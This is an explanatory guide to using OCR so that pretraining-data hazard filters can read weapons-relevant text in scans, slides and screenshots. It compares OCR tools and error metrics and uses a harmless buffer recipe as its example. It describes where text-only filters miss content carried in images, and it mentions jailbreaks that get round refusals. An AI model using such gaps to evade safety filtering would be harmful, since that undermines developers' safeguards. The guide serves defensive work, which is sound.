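# Using OCR to screen text in images, slides and scanned pages for hazardous content before AI training

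## What hazard filters read, and what they miss in images and scans

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of text into machine-readable characters. Libraries and offices use it to make scanned paper searchable. AI developers can now also use it to check images of text for weapons-relevant knowledge before a model trains on them. They need OCR for this because published hazard filters work on characters, while a good deal of technical writing circulates as photographed pages, lecture slides and screenshots.

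A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of documents or, for some models, of images. With text, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across hundreds of millions of documents, and it learns facts as well as grammar from doing so. Developers assemble the corpus by machine, and nobody reads all of it. *FinePDFs* (2025), Hugging Face's account of making a training dataset from PDF files, reports that developers have historically taken almost all of their pretraining data from the web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

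### Why developers filter, and what their filters read

Some documents in a corpus of that size could help a person make a weapon. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that Anthropic's experiments were motivated by the worry that knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons could enable people with only basic technical backgrounds to develop weapons of mass destruction.

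A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or place a second program between the model and the user to block them. Either way, the knowledge stays in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and users can still reach it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a refusal. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard, which is the case for keeping the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on filtered text and then tried to teach them the missing biology. After 300 million tokens of this training, the filtered models still did worse on the subject than an unfiltered one. However, they could use dangerous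 information that someone placed in the prompt, so filtering does little to stop a model from using information it can look up.

Screening uses two kinds of tool, often in sequence. A blocklist is a list of terms whose exact appearance in a document triggers removal or closer review. A hazard classifier is a program that scores text for dangerous knowledge, and the developer removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Two measures of a filter's performance are recall, the share of hazardous items that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged items that are hazardous. If a collection holds 20 hazardous documents and a filter flags 25 documents, 15 of them hazardous, recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. A lower threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision, because the filter also removes more harmless chemistry and biology.

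Published filters of this kind score only text. Chen and colleagues scored documents, and Rathi and Radford scored single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues state that they studied only "unimodal" models, which handle one kind of data, and leave models that handle several kinds to future work. OpenAI writes in the *gpt-oss* model card that it used a text-only dataset and filtered it with the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

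That claim covers only what has been published, and some company may well screen its training images for weapons knowledge without having said so. In a blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, its joint study with the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI observed that the model providers who report filtering for safety do not describe their methods or how much data they remove. Developers also differ in what they look for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for personal data and for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

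Filters exist for other kinds of data. Developers of biological models filter the genetic or protein sequences those models learn from. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. For pictures, the closest precedent concerns offensive content. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) describes the removal of 7,531 toxic images from the pretraining set of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. That sort of filter looks for hateful or explicit material, not laboratory instructions. NVIDIA documents another filter, for files that mix pictures with prose, which drops files whose ratio of images to words falls outside a set range but doesn't read any text inside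 the images.

### One page in five forms

Phosphate-buffered saline, a salt solution that laboratories use to rinse cells, is a harmless example for showing where filters miss text. A common recipe for one litre calls for 8 g of sodium chloride, 0.2 g of potassium chloride, 1.44 g of disodium phosphate and 0.24 g of monopotassium phosphate in distilled water, at a pH of 7.4. In this example, a filter is built to catch buffer recipes, and someone has published this one in five ways.

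When the recipe is an ordinary web page, its text is stored as characters between formatting tags. A program strips the tags, and the filter receives every ingredient and quantity.

In a **born-digital PDF**, the author typed the recipe in a word processor and exported it. A PDF stores instructions for drawing letters, lines and images at set positions. The letters are stored as machine-readable characters, called the text layer, which a parser can extract without analyzing an image of the page. The filter then receives all the words, though perhaps out of order, because the file doesn't record which sentence or table row a letter belongs to. *DR Pixel* (2026) reports that software that reduces a page to text commonly parses tables and equations wrongly, and either reduces figures to their captions or drops them. If the recipe is a table, the quantities may end up far from the salts. A blocklist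 would still find "monopotassium phosphate", but a classifier that depends on context would have less information to use.

When someone photographs the pages of an old printed manual and saves them as a PDF, the file may contain one large picture per page and no text layer. A parser then returns an empty string, which contains no blocked terms, so a pipeline that does not check for missing text records the manual as clean. Some scanning software runs OCR during scanning and stores the result as an invisible text layer, in which case the filter receives that transcription, including any mistakes.

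When a lecturer posts a slide on a course website as a picture, the filter reads only the text that accompanies it. This may include a caption, which visitors see beside the image, and alt text, a description in the page's code that screen readers speak aloud for blind users and browsers show if the image fails to load. The text might be something like "Week 3, buffer preparation". A cautious filter could act on that because it reveals the subject, but the filter can't read the recipe on the slide.

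A student takes a screenshot of a hazardous recipe on a phone and posts it to a forum with the question "does this look right to anyone?" The image has no caption, and its alt text is missing or is a file name. The filter receives only the question, because the screenshot turned the recipe's text into pixels.

A person with normal eyesight gets the same recipe from all five.

### Text-only corpora and image corpora

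Whether the missing text matters for safety depends on what the model trains on. If it trains only on text, as OpenAI describes for gpt-oss, a scanned page can reach it only as a transcript, and the filter checks that same transcript. If nobody transcribes the page, the filter misses it, but the model doesn't train on it either. Poor transcription hurts both, though not equally, because a blocklist needs exact spelling and a language model can often make sense of a misspelt word.

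With an image corpus, the filter and the model can receive different data. Developers build these corpora for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Typical uses include describing a picture and answering questions about it, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. During training the model receives the pixels, but a filter that scores only text receives the caption or alt text, or nothing, so the model can learn from words in the image that were never screened.

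| Form of the recipe | Text filter, no OCR | Model with a text-only corpus, no OCR | Model with an image corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Full recipe | Full recipe | Full recipe, as text |
| Born-digital PDF | Full recipe, order uncertain | The same characters | Picture of the page, if the developer renders it |
| Scan without a text layer | Nothing | Nothing | Picture of the page |
| Slide image | Caption or alt text | The same caption or alt text | Picture of the slide, with its caption |
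| Screenshot | The surrounding post | The same post | Picture of the screen, with the post |

The last column is a safety problem only if models acquire knowledge from pictures of text. They can almost certainly read it. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) turned passages into images and asked VLMs to transcribe them. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored above 99.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in the same order. These were clean computer-made images, much easier to read than a photographed manual. The paper also found that models that could transcribe an image still used its content differently from the same passage in plain text, so the two forms shouldn't be treated as equivalent.

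The best evidence on whether models can learn from page images during training, rather than just read them on request, comes from *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training several existing models on scientific PDFs. They trained one version of each model on text that a parser had extracted from the PDFs, about 80 billion tokens, and another on images of the same pages, about 20 billion visual tokens. A vision encoder converts each page image into a sequence of numerical features, one for each small patch of the page, and the program discards blank patches. The language model then learns to pick out the features of the next patch from among those of other patches. The method never produces text from the page. Everything else stayed the same between the two versions, including the starting model, the other training text and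 the final round of fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues then tested both versions on questions that contained no images. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 scored 39.7 before the extra training, 43.9 after training on the extracted text and 47.1 after training on the page images. This result is more striking because Llama 3.1 was designed to handle only language. Qwen 3.5, which already handled images, scored 77.8, 76.2 and 79.3 in the same order. The advantage of images was largest on test items with many figures, equations and tables. On items that were mostly text, the two versions scored about the same. This is a concern for hazard filtering because it suggests that a model can learn about as much from an image of a page of prose as from the extracted text.

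That reading needs some care because the models had all learned language from text beforehand, and the continued training also included text. Zhang and colleagues caution that their method is not independent of language pretraining, and they tested it mainly on dense scientific PDFs. GPQA also measures general scientific knowledge and reasoning, so a higher score does not show that the model can now repeat a particular line from a page, which is closer to what a weapons filter is meant to prevent.

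Work on individual facts gives a more mixed picture. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), researchers supplied facts to a model only through training images and then questioned it in text. The models in this study can produce pictures as well as text, so the researchers could also ask for each fact as a picture and compute a gap:

access gap = share of facts correct in generated pictures − share of facts correct in text answers

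The model could use some of the knowledge in text answers, but many associations it could draw never appeared in its text. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) similarly found that knowledge researchers added in one form, images or text, did not readily carry over to the other.

Some, but not all, of what a model learns from images carries over to its text answers. I would not advise developers to take comfort in that limit, because the same results imply that a hazard test made up of text questions can miss knowledge the model would reveal when shown a picture or asked to produce one.

 

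Training on page images has also moved beyond the experimental stage. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Zhang and colleagues' approach for its 397-billion-parameter science model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the laboratory's report on the model, cites as an advantage that the method needs "neither OCR and layout parsing" nor human labels. A second stream of the model's training data does use OCR. Software transcribes each PDF page, crops the figures, tables and equations as images, and recombines them with the text in reading order. The laboratory then keeps the pages on which the images help a language model predict the text. This stream concentrates on the life sciences, chemistry and materials science, the first two of which matter most to a filter for biological and chemical weapons. A text filter could read the transcribed paragraphs, but a protocol inside a cropped table may reach the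 model as an image, which the filter can't read.

Rendering pages as images also creates an avoidable gap. A born-digital PDF has a usable text layer, but a pipeline that converts the file straight to page images never extracts it, so a text filter has nothing to score. The developer can easily fix this by extracting and scoring the text layer before rendering the page, but this doesn't work for scans, slides and screenshots.

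A filter's recall also depends on whether the training corpus includes images. Suppose the filter that caught 15 of 20 hazardous documents faces 20 more hazardous pages that exist only as scans. If the corpus is text-only and no OCR is run, the scans never reach the model, and the filter's recall is still 75%. If the corpus includes images, the scans do reach the model, so the filter has caught only 15 of 40 and its recall is 37.5%. A test set of only text documents would still show 75%.

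### The two effects of OCR

OCR gives filters more text to screen, but it also adds to the text models can learn from, because a transcript good enough to score is usually good enough to train on. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), which presents a model for reading documents, lists building training corpora for language models among the uses of such software. It also notes that people keep much of their knowledge in document images, from technical standards to handwritten notes. Hugging Face extracted more than 3 trillion tokens from PDFs that makers of open datasets had largely ignored. Only part of that total came through OCR, since the team read the text layer wherever it could, but no language model could have learned from the scanned part in its original form.

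Whether OCR reduces or increases a model's exposure to hazardous text depends on the corpus. Suppose that 20 hazardous pages exist only as scans, and that a filter catches 75% of them once they are transcribed. If the model trains on an image corpus, it sees all 20 pages without OCR screening and five with it. If it trains on a text-only corpus, it sees none of the pages without OCR, but it sees five if the developer transcribes the scans, runs the same filter and adds the remaining text to the corpus.

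A developer with an image corpus can avoid the second effect by discarding the transcripts after scoring them. In a text-only corpus, the transcripts are the training data, so the hazard filter has to run after OCR and before training, but nothing guarantees that it will. Hugging Face's listed processing steps for FinePDFs include removing duplicates, spam and email addresses, but not hazardous knowledge, so whoever trains on the data has to filter for it.

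## Choosing a method to turn page images into text

A hazard classifier needs text, and a developer can get text from a page in four ways. A parser copies the characters from a PDF's text layer. A classical OCR engine finds the lines of print in an image and recognises the characters in each line. A pipeline splits the page into parts, such as paragraphs, tables and formulas, and runs a separate program on each part. An end-to-end model takes an image of the whole page and outputs its text.

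Some transcription faults matter more for hazard screening than for other uses. A classifier will probably give a page much the same score if a heading is transcribed as ordinary text, but if a table is missing from the transcript, the classifier may receive none of the quantities in a recipe.

### Reading the text layer

The Python libraries PyMuPDF and pypdfium2 extract text layers from PDFs. PyMuPDF uses the MuPDF engine, and pypdfium2 uses PDFium, which displays PDFs in Chrome. Either library reads the instructions for drawing a page and collects each character with its position. A PDF font may number its characters in its own way, so the library uses a table in the file to convert each number to a standard character. It then groups the characters into words and lines based on the gaps between them.

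*olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) shows the records that a PDF holds for the paper's own title. Each letter has a separate entry with a font, a size of about 24.8 and coordinates.

The main advantage of this method is accuracy. The parser copies characters instead of recognising shapes, so "1.44 g" in the file stays "1.44 g" in the transcript. It also runs without a graphics processor (GPU). But it can scramble word order, and a faulty character table turns readable print into nonsense.

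### Classical OCR

OCR research began in the 1950s, and the first commercial tools appeared in the late 1970s. Poznanski and colleagues describe Tesseract, released in 2006, as the first high-quality open-source OCR toolkit. Tesseract is still the usual example of the classical approach.

Tesseract first converts the image to black and white, groups the dark pixels into shapes and joins neighbouring shapes into lines of text. Early versions then cut each line into characters and compared their outlines with stored examples. Since version 4, Tesseract has by default passed the image of a whole line through a small neural network, which outputs the characters in order.

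Tesseract runs on an ordinary processor and reports a confidence value for each word, so a developer can send pages with low values to a slower method. It handles layout poorly. *Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) notes that Tesseract goes line by line and treats superscripts and subscripts like the text around them, so a cell count of 10⁶ can become 106. A table comes out as lines of words without cell boundaries, so a classifier has no reliable way to match each quantity to its salt.

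### Pipelines of specialised models

Pipelines start with layout analysis. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) lists the other typical stages as text detection, text recognition, table extraction and reading-order reconstruction.

Suppose a scanned manual prints the buffer recipe as a table below a paragraph of instructions. A layout model draws a box around each part of the page and labels the boxes "paragraph" and "table". A text recogniser transcribes the paragraph. A table model works out the rows and columns and puts each word in its cell, so "monopotassium phosphate" and "0.24 g" end up in the same row. A formula model handles any equations. The pipeline then sorts the boxes into reading order and joins the results.

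MinerU and Marker are open-source pipelines of this kind, though MinerU has since changed its design. Docling, which IBM researchers started, can also take the characters on a born-digital page from the file's text layer and use its layout models only to find the structure. This avoids recognition errors and keeps the tables in order.

A developer using a pipeline can inspect the output of each stage and replace one model without retraining the others. But an early mistake can affect every later stage. If the layout model labels the recipe table a picture, the table model never runs on it, and the quantities stay in an image that the classifier can't score. A developer who uses a pipeline for screening should therefore also run text recognition on the boxes labeled "picture".

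Taghadouini and colleagues add that pipelines take a lot of work to adapt. To improve one on a new kind of document, a team may need new annotations of layout regions, table structure and reading order, and then has to coordinate changes across the stages. The researchers had a reason to stress this because they were presenting an end-to-end alternative, but the point still applies to anyone screening an unusual collection, such as decades of typewritten laboratory manuals.

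### Nougat, the first end-to-end model for scientific PDFs

Blecher and colleagues at Meta built Nougat (Neural Optical Understanding for Academic Documents), a single model that turns a picture of a scientific page directly into structured text. It doesn't need a separate program to find lines or characters.

The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text decoder. The software first crops the page's margins and fits the page into 896 by 672 pixels. The encoder, a type of neural network called a Swin Transformer, divides this image into small windows and combines information across them, layer by layer, to produce features for each patch of the page. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, up to 4,096 tokens. At each step it uses the page features and the tokens already written to select the next token with the highest score. The larger of the model's two versions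 has 350 million parameters.

The output is in a lightweight markup language that marks headings and bold and italic text. Formulas and tables are in LaTeX, the typesetting language many scientists use to write papers, so superscripts are preserved.

To train the model on page images with correct transcripts, Blecher and colleagues collected the LaTeX source and finished PDF of 1,748,201 articles from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. One program converted the source into web pages with consistent formatting, and a second converted those into the markup. About 7.5 million training pages came from arXiv, and about half a million more came from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Slightly fewer came from a library of industry documents, which taught the model basic OCR of scans.

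The source of an article doesn't show where one page ends and the next begins, so the team had to find the breaks. They extracted the text layer of each PDF and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words in a paragraph, which page it was on. The predictions contained errors. To choose the best break between page *i* and page *i* + 1, the team computed a measure of how mixed a run of paragraphs was:

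G = (number of paragraphs in the run) × (1 − p(i)² − p(i+1)²)

Here p(i) is the share of paragraphs in the run that the classifier assigned to page *i*. G is zero if all of them belong to one page. The best break is the position that minimizes the sum of G for the runs on either side.

If ten paragraphs have the predicted pages 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, a break after the third paragraph scores 0 for the first run and about 2.86 for the second. A break after the sixth scores about 1.67 and 0, the lowest total of any position, so the program puts the break there and treats the early "2" as a mistake. It then compares the sentences around the break with the text layer to find exactly where the page changes. Only about 47% of pages passed the team's threshold for a reliable match.

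Almost all of these pages were clean exports from software. To prepare the model for scans, the team blurred and distorted the images during training, added noise, and made strokes too thick or too thin.

#### Repetition loops

Nougat sometimes repeats the same sentence until it runs out of tokens. This happened on 1.5% of the test pages and more often on documents unlike the training papers. The loops usually followed a mistake. In one example from an old textbook, the model wrote a comma where the page had a full stop and then started looping. Some loops are hard to catch by looking for identical text, because the model alternates between two sentences or changes a few words each time.

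Replacing random tokens in the training transcripts trained the model to continue after an error and reduced failed conversions of unfamiliar documents by 32%.

They also devised a way to detect loops from the score of each chosen token. These scores normally vary in an irregular way, but in a loop they settle into a steady pattern. The test has two steps:

VarWin(x) = variance of the scores in a window of 15 tokens starting at token x

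VarEnd(x) = variance of the VarWin values from token x to the end of the transcript

The program classifies the transcript as repetitive if VarEnd falls below 6.75 and stays there. To stop a loop during generation, it applies the same test to the last 200 tokens with half the threshold.

When an OCR model gets stuck in a loop, it repeats one sentence and leaves out the rest of the page. A hazard classifier may then label the repeated sentence harmless, so a developer should record the page as unread and try it again.

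#### Results and successors

Blecher and colleagues scored Nougat by edit distance, which is the number of characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to correct its output, divided by the total number of characters. On arXiv papers, the larger version scored 0.058 for prose, 0.128 for formulas and 0.211 for tables, so prose needed about six corrections per 100 characters. Some of the formula errors were harmless, because LaTeX allows several ways to write the same equation.

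Across whole pages, Nougat scored 0.071 and the PDFs' own text layers scored 0.255, where lower is better. The comparison favoured Nougat because the reference transcripts used its markup, which a text layer doesn't contain, so the gap doesn't show that the text layers had more misread letters. The test papers also resembled the training papers, and Nougat's team reports noticeably worse results on scans of old books. Nearly all the training pages were in English, and the model immediately starts repeating itself on non-Latin scripts.

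Nougat is no longer a good first choice. Since 2025, developers of OCR models have generally started from a vision-language model that already handles images and several languages, and trained it further on pages transcribed by a larger one. These pages don't need LaTeX sources, so they can include letters, brochures and scans. Taghadouini and colleagues first used a Nougat-style process to match source text to pages, but found too many conversion and alignment errors. They switched to nvpdftex, an NVIDIA tool that hooks into the LaTeX typesetting program and records the text and its exact position as each page is drawn, which removes the need to guess where pages break.

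### olmOCR

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released olmOCR in February 2025 to produce training text from PDFs. It is one of the best-documented OCR systems because Ai2 published the model, its training data and the code.

#### The first version

The first version of olmOCR gave its model both an image of the page and text from the PDF's text layer, an approach that Poznanski and colleagues call document anchoring. A parser extracted blocks of text and the positions of images from the PDF, and the software added a selection of them to the prompt, starting with those near the beginning and end of the document. The text helped the model get the characters right, while the image showed how they were arranged on the page. When the team supplied only the image, models were more likely to complete unfinished sentences or invent text where the image was unclear. If a scan had no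 text layer, olmOCR worked from the image alone.

The model is a version of Qwen2-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, which the team trained on 266,135 pages. Of these, 249,332 came from PDFs on the public web and 16,803 from scanned books in the Internet Archive. The team estimates that 60% of the web documents were academic, 12% were brochures, 11% were legal and only 2% were slideshows. The team removed documents that weren't in English or contained very little text.

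OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the transcripts for training. Its instructions were to record the page's language, orientation and tables before transcribing the text, and to return nothing if the page had no text. The team rejected Google's Gemini 1.5 because many requests failed with an error meaning that the output was too close to Gemini's own training data. That problem had nearly disappeared by the time olmOCR came out, but an outside service used for screening can still decline to transcribe a page, and the filter should not treat that page as having no text.

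If the model labels a page as sideways, the software rotates the page and runs the model again. If the output is malformed or too long, which usually means a repetition loop, the software retries at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. After repeated failures, it extracts the text layer instead.

This last step works better for Ai2's purpose than for hazard filtering. The fallback still gives the classifier most of the words on a born-digital page, but none on a scan with no text layer. The settings in Ai2's *olmOCR* (2025), the system's code repository, allow one failed page in 250 by default. That is a small loss for a training corpus, but a hazardous procedure can fit on one page. A developer who uses olmOCR for screening should log every page that triggers the fallback and use another method on the scans among them.

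Ai2 also tested whether better transcripts improve a language model. It continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens from academic PDFs, once with text from an older tool, Grobid, and once with text from olmOCR. The model's average benchmark score was 53.9 with Grobid and 55.2 with olmOCR. Developers building a text corpus therefore have a reason besides safety to want good OCR.

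#### olmOCR 2

The second version, from October 2025, changed the training method. In *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*, Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) first trained a newer Qwen model on 267,962 transcribed pages, including 9,828 from national archives. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model writes headings in Markdown, a simple text format, tables in HTML and formulas in LaTeX.

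The scores come from unit tests, which are small checks that either pass or fail. One test might check that a phrase appears in the transcript, and another that a table cell containing "0.24 g" is to the right of one containing "monopotassium phosphate". Other tests check the order of sentences, the appearance of formulas and whether the output contains long repetitions.

People would need too long to write such tests for thousands of pages, so the team automated the work:

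1. They sampled difficult pages from real PDFs.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, analysed each page's layout and wrote a web page that resembled it.
3. The software turned the web page into an image, and Claude compared it with the original and corrected the code.
4. A program generated tests from the code of the finished web page.

The OCR model trains on the image of the new web page, not the original. If Claude misreads a number, the wrong number appears in both the image and the test, so the test is still valid. The process produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages.

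During training, the model transcribes each page 28 times. An attempt that passes four out of six tests gets a reward of 0.67, and training favours attempts that do better than others on the same page. There are two smaller rewards, one for ending the output properly and one for beginning it with information about the page. The team repeated the process six times with different random seeds and averaged the resulting models' weights.

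This mostly improved results on tables and formulas. *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) reports that it added little on old scans of ordinary text, where the difficulty is recognising faded or irregular characters. The model still fails more than half of the tests on such scans, although Ai2's *olmOCR 2* announcement reports that it now correctly reads the handwritten date on a letter Abraham Lincoln wrote in January 1864, which earlier versions misread.

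Some of the largest gains came from simpler changes. The first version wrote its output as JSON, a data format that requires quotation marks to be paired. After the team switched to the less strict YAML, the share of pages that needed another attempt fell from about 40% to about 1%. They also set the software to begin at a temperature of 0.1 and raise it only when an attempt fails, which cut the rate of final failures to about 0.01%. Finally, they fixed a bug that had left blank pages out of the training data and led the model to invent text when it received one.

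olmOCR 2 seems to have dropped document anchoring. The repository's help text describes the anchor-text setting as "not used for new models", so the model appears to rely on the page image even when a good text layer exists. For a born-digital page, it makes sense to score the text layer as well.

olmOCR 2's training rewards the model for leaving out headers, footers and page numbers, which would interrupt the sentences in a training corpus. This needs care in a hazard filter because a running header may be the only text that shows the subject of a page from the middle of a manual.

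Ai2 has used olmOCR to convert more than 100 million PDFs into about a trillion tokens of training data for its Olmo 3 language models. Hundreds of copies of the software can share the work, using lock files on a shared disk to prevent two of them from processing the same documents. This shows that an end-to-end model can run reliably on a corpus of that size. However, Ai2 was making training text, and the project's papers report no test of how many hazardous pages the transcripts would reveal.

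### Newer open models

Many newer models have fewer parameters than olmOCR, which has 7 billion. They differ mainly in how they represent a page and whether they divide it before transcribing it.

**DeepSeek-OCR** tries to represent a page with as few visual tokens as possible. In one of its standard modes, the encoder divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches, and a compressor reduces them to 256 tokens. The decoder has about 3 billion parameters but uses only 570 million of them at a time. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, describe the trade-off with a ratio:

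compression ratio = text tokens on the page ÷ visual tokens that represent it

A page of 1,000 text tokens encoded as 100 visual tokens has a text-to-visual token ratio of 10. In testing, the model transcribed about 97% of the text correctly below that ratio, but only about 60% at a ratio of 20. For screening, a developer should choose one of the modes that use more visual tokens.

DeepSeek-OCR could be useful for chemistry because it can turn a drawing of a molecule into SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of letters and symbols. Wei and colleagues trained it to do this on 5 million images of chemical structures. Most OCR tools would leave such drawings as pictures. A classifier or blocklist would still have to recognise SMILES for this to help.

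The model also relies heavily on context to read a page. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that its performance fell from about 90% to 20% when the words and sentences in test pages were altered so that context no longer helped. Traditional OCR pipelines were much more robust to these changes than end-to-end models. This matters for technical pages, where a reader often can't predict a quantity or catalogue number from the surrounding sentence.

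**PaddleOCR-VL** is a pipeline in which a layout model finds the regions of the page and a VLM with 0.9 billion parameters transcribes each one. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) tests it on pages that were scanned, warped, tilted, unevenly lit or photographed from a screen. The model scored 93 out of 100 overall, so it is a reasonable candidate for photographed manuals.

**MinerU 2.5** uses one VLM in two steps. The model first finds the layout from a reduced image of the page, then transcribes each region from a full-resolution crop. This preserves the detail in small print without processing the whole page at full resolution.

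**dots.ocr**, developed by a team at the Chinese social media company RedNote, also uses a single VLM for both layout detection and transcription, and it covers many languages. The French company LightOn calls it a pipeline because it needs several model calls per page, but Poznanski and colleagues list it among the end-to-end systems.

**LightOnOCR-2** is the simplest of these models to run, with 1 billion parameters and one call per page. Taghadouini and colleagues at LightOn trained it on 43 million pages, most of which a much larger VLM had transcribed. They reversed olmOCR's rule on headers and footers by rewarding the model for including them, which suits hazard screening better. One version also gives the coordinates of pictures on the page, so another program can crop the pictures and look for text in them.

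The model may skip the text in slides and screenshots, because its training data gave a standard image placeholder as the correct answer for pages that consisted of one large picture. A developer should test the model on slides saved as pictures, and treat any transcript that contains only a placeholder as an unread page.

Resolution affects all of these models. LightOn tested its first model on the same documents with images measuring 1,024 and then 1,540 pixels on the longest side. Its pass rate on tests of dense small print rose from 65.8% to 88.7%, while its score on old scans hardly changed. Larger images help when the print is small, but they can't restore detail missing from a poor scan.

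Licences may also limit the choice. Poznanski and colleagues list olmOCR 2 under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek-OCR under the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use with few conditions. Marker and MinerU have open licences with more restrictions on use.

#### Whole-page and two-step models in 2026

The newest results don't settle whether it is better to divide the page before transcribing it. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model that transcribes whole pages and scored higher than PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and an updated MinerU on the field's most widely used benchmark. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports a score 0.25 points higher than OvisOCR2's for a two-step model of the same size. The Xiaomi model was better at formulas, but OvisOCR2 made fewer errors in ordinary text and reading order, which probably matter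 more for classification.

These rankings change within months, and the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) followed in October. They also depend on the condition of the pages. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR-2 dropped from 63 points on clean pages to 39 on real-world ones, while Logics-Parsing-v2 lost only about five points. A developer should therefore compare two or three models on pages from the collection it plans to screen, and give less weight to small differences on a public benchmark.

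### Matching the method to the material

A large corpus contains many kinds of page, so a developer will usually need more than one method. For difficult scans it can be worth running two methods on the same page, such as Tesseract and an end-to-end model, because their mistakes tend to differ. Tesseract may turn a faded word into a string of wrong letters, while an end-to-end model may replace it with a plausible word that isn't on the page. If the filter flags a page when either transcript scores above the threshold, it will catch everything that either method would have caught alone. It will also flag more harmless pages, and the developer has to pay for both runs.

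The table gives a starting point for four common kinds of material.

| Material | Method to try first | Reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean article, born-digital | PyMuPDF or pypdfium2; add an end-to-end model if formulas or tables hold the important details | The file already contains the exact characters | Scrambled columns, nonsense characters, flattened formulas |
| Old scan | An end-to-end model with scans in its training data, such as olmOCR 2 or LightOnOCR-2, with Tesseract as a second reading | The model can use context when print has faded, and Tesseract relies on it less | Loops, invented words and empty fallbacks |
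| Slide | The text layer if the slide is a PDF export; otherwise an end-to-end model at high resolution | Slides mix short phrases, small labels and pictures | Image placeholders in place of text |
| Table-heavy manual | Docling if there is a text layer; for scans, MinerU 2.5, PaddleOCR-VL or olmOCR 2 | These methods keep each quantity in the same row as its ingredient | Tables that the software has treated as pictures, and missing headers |

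## Checking how accurate the transcription is

A developer who has chosen two or three OCR methods needs to know how often each one gets the text wrong. The basic check is to compare a transcript with a correct copy of the same page and count the differences. Public benchmarks do this on fixed sets of pages. They help narrow the choice, but their scores depend heavily on which pages they contain, so the developer also has to measure errors on its own collection.

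### Counting wrong characters and words

The character error rate (CER) is the number of character changes that would correct a transcript, divided by the length of the true text:

CER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of wrong characters, D the number of missing characters, I the number of extra characters and N the number of characters in the true text. A program looks for the smallest set of changes that turns one text into the other. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula but counts words.

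The line "Add 1.44 g of disodium phosphate", from the buffer recipe, has 32 characters including spaces, and six words. An OCR method might get it wrong in several ways:

| Transcript | Mistake | CER | WER | Effect on the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1.44 g of disodiurn phosphate | "m" read as "rn" (one wrong character, one extra) | 2/32 = 6.3% | 1/6 = 16.7% | None, for most readers |
| Add 7.44 g of disodium phosphate | "1" read as "7" | 1/32 = 3.1% | 1/6 = 16.7% | Five times too much salt |
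| Add 1.44 mg of disodium phosphate | An extra "m" | 1/32 = 3.1% | 1/6 = 16.7% | A thousandth of the amount |
| Add 1.44 g of phosphate | A missing word and space | 9/32 = 28.1% | 1/6 = 16.7% | The reader can't tell which phosphate to use |

All four mistakes give the same WER because each affects one word. The CER is twice as high for the harmless misspelling as for the wrong digit or unit. On a full page of 2,000 characters, the wrong digit alone would give a CER of 0.05%, so a page can have a very low CER even if the transcribed recipe doesn't work.

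The CER can also exceed 100%, because a transcript can have more extra characters than the page has characters. Normalised edit distance avoids this, usually by dividing by the length of the longer text:

normalised edit distance = (S + D + I) ÷ length of the longer text

Suppose a page has 1,000 characters, and a model transcribes all of them correctly but adds 4,000 characters of repetition. The CER is 400% and the normalised edit distance is 0.8. If the model instead skips half the page and gets the rest right, the CER is 50% and the distance is 0.5. The second transcript scores better on both measures, but it is worse for hazard screening because the missing half could contain the hazardous content.

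### olmOCR-bench

Edit distance works badly for tables and formulas, because there are many correct ways to write the same table in HTML. In their 2026 paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Poznanski and colleagues compare two transcripts of a small table. The first bolded each cell separately instead of the whole row. It looked identical to the original on screen, but its edit distance was 32.08. The second moved a score of 0.4 into the column for model size, which changed the number's meaning, but its edit distance was only 3.70.

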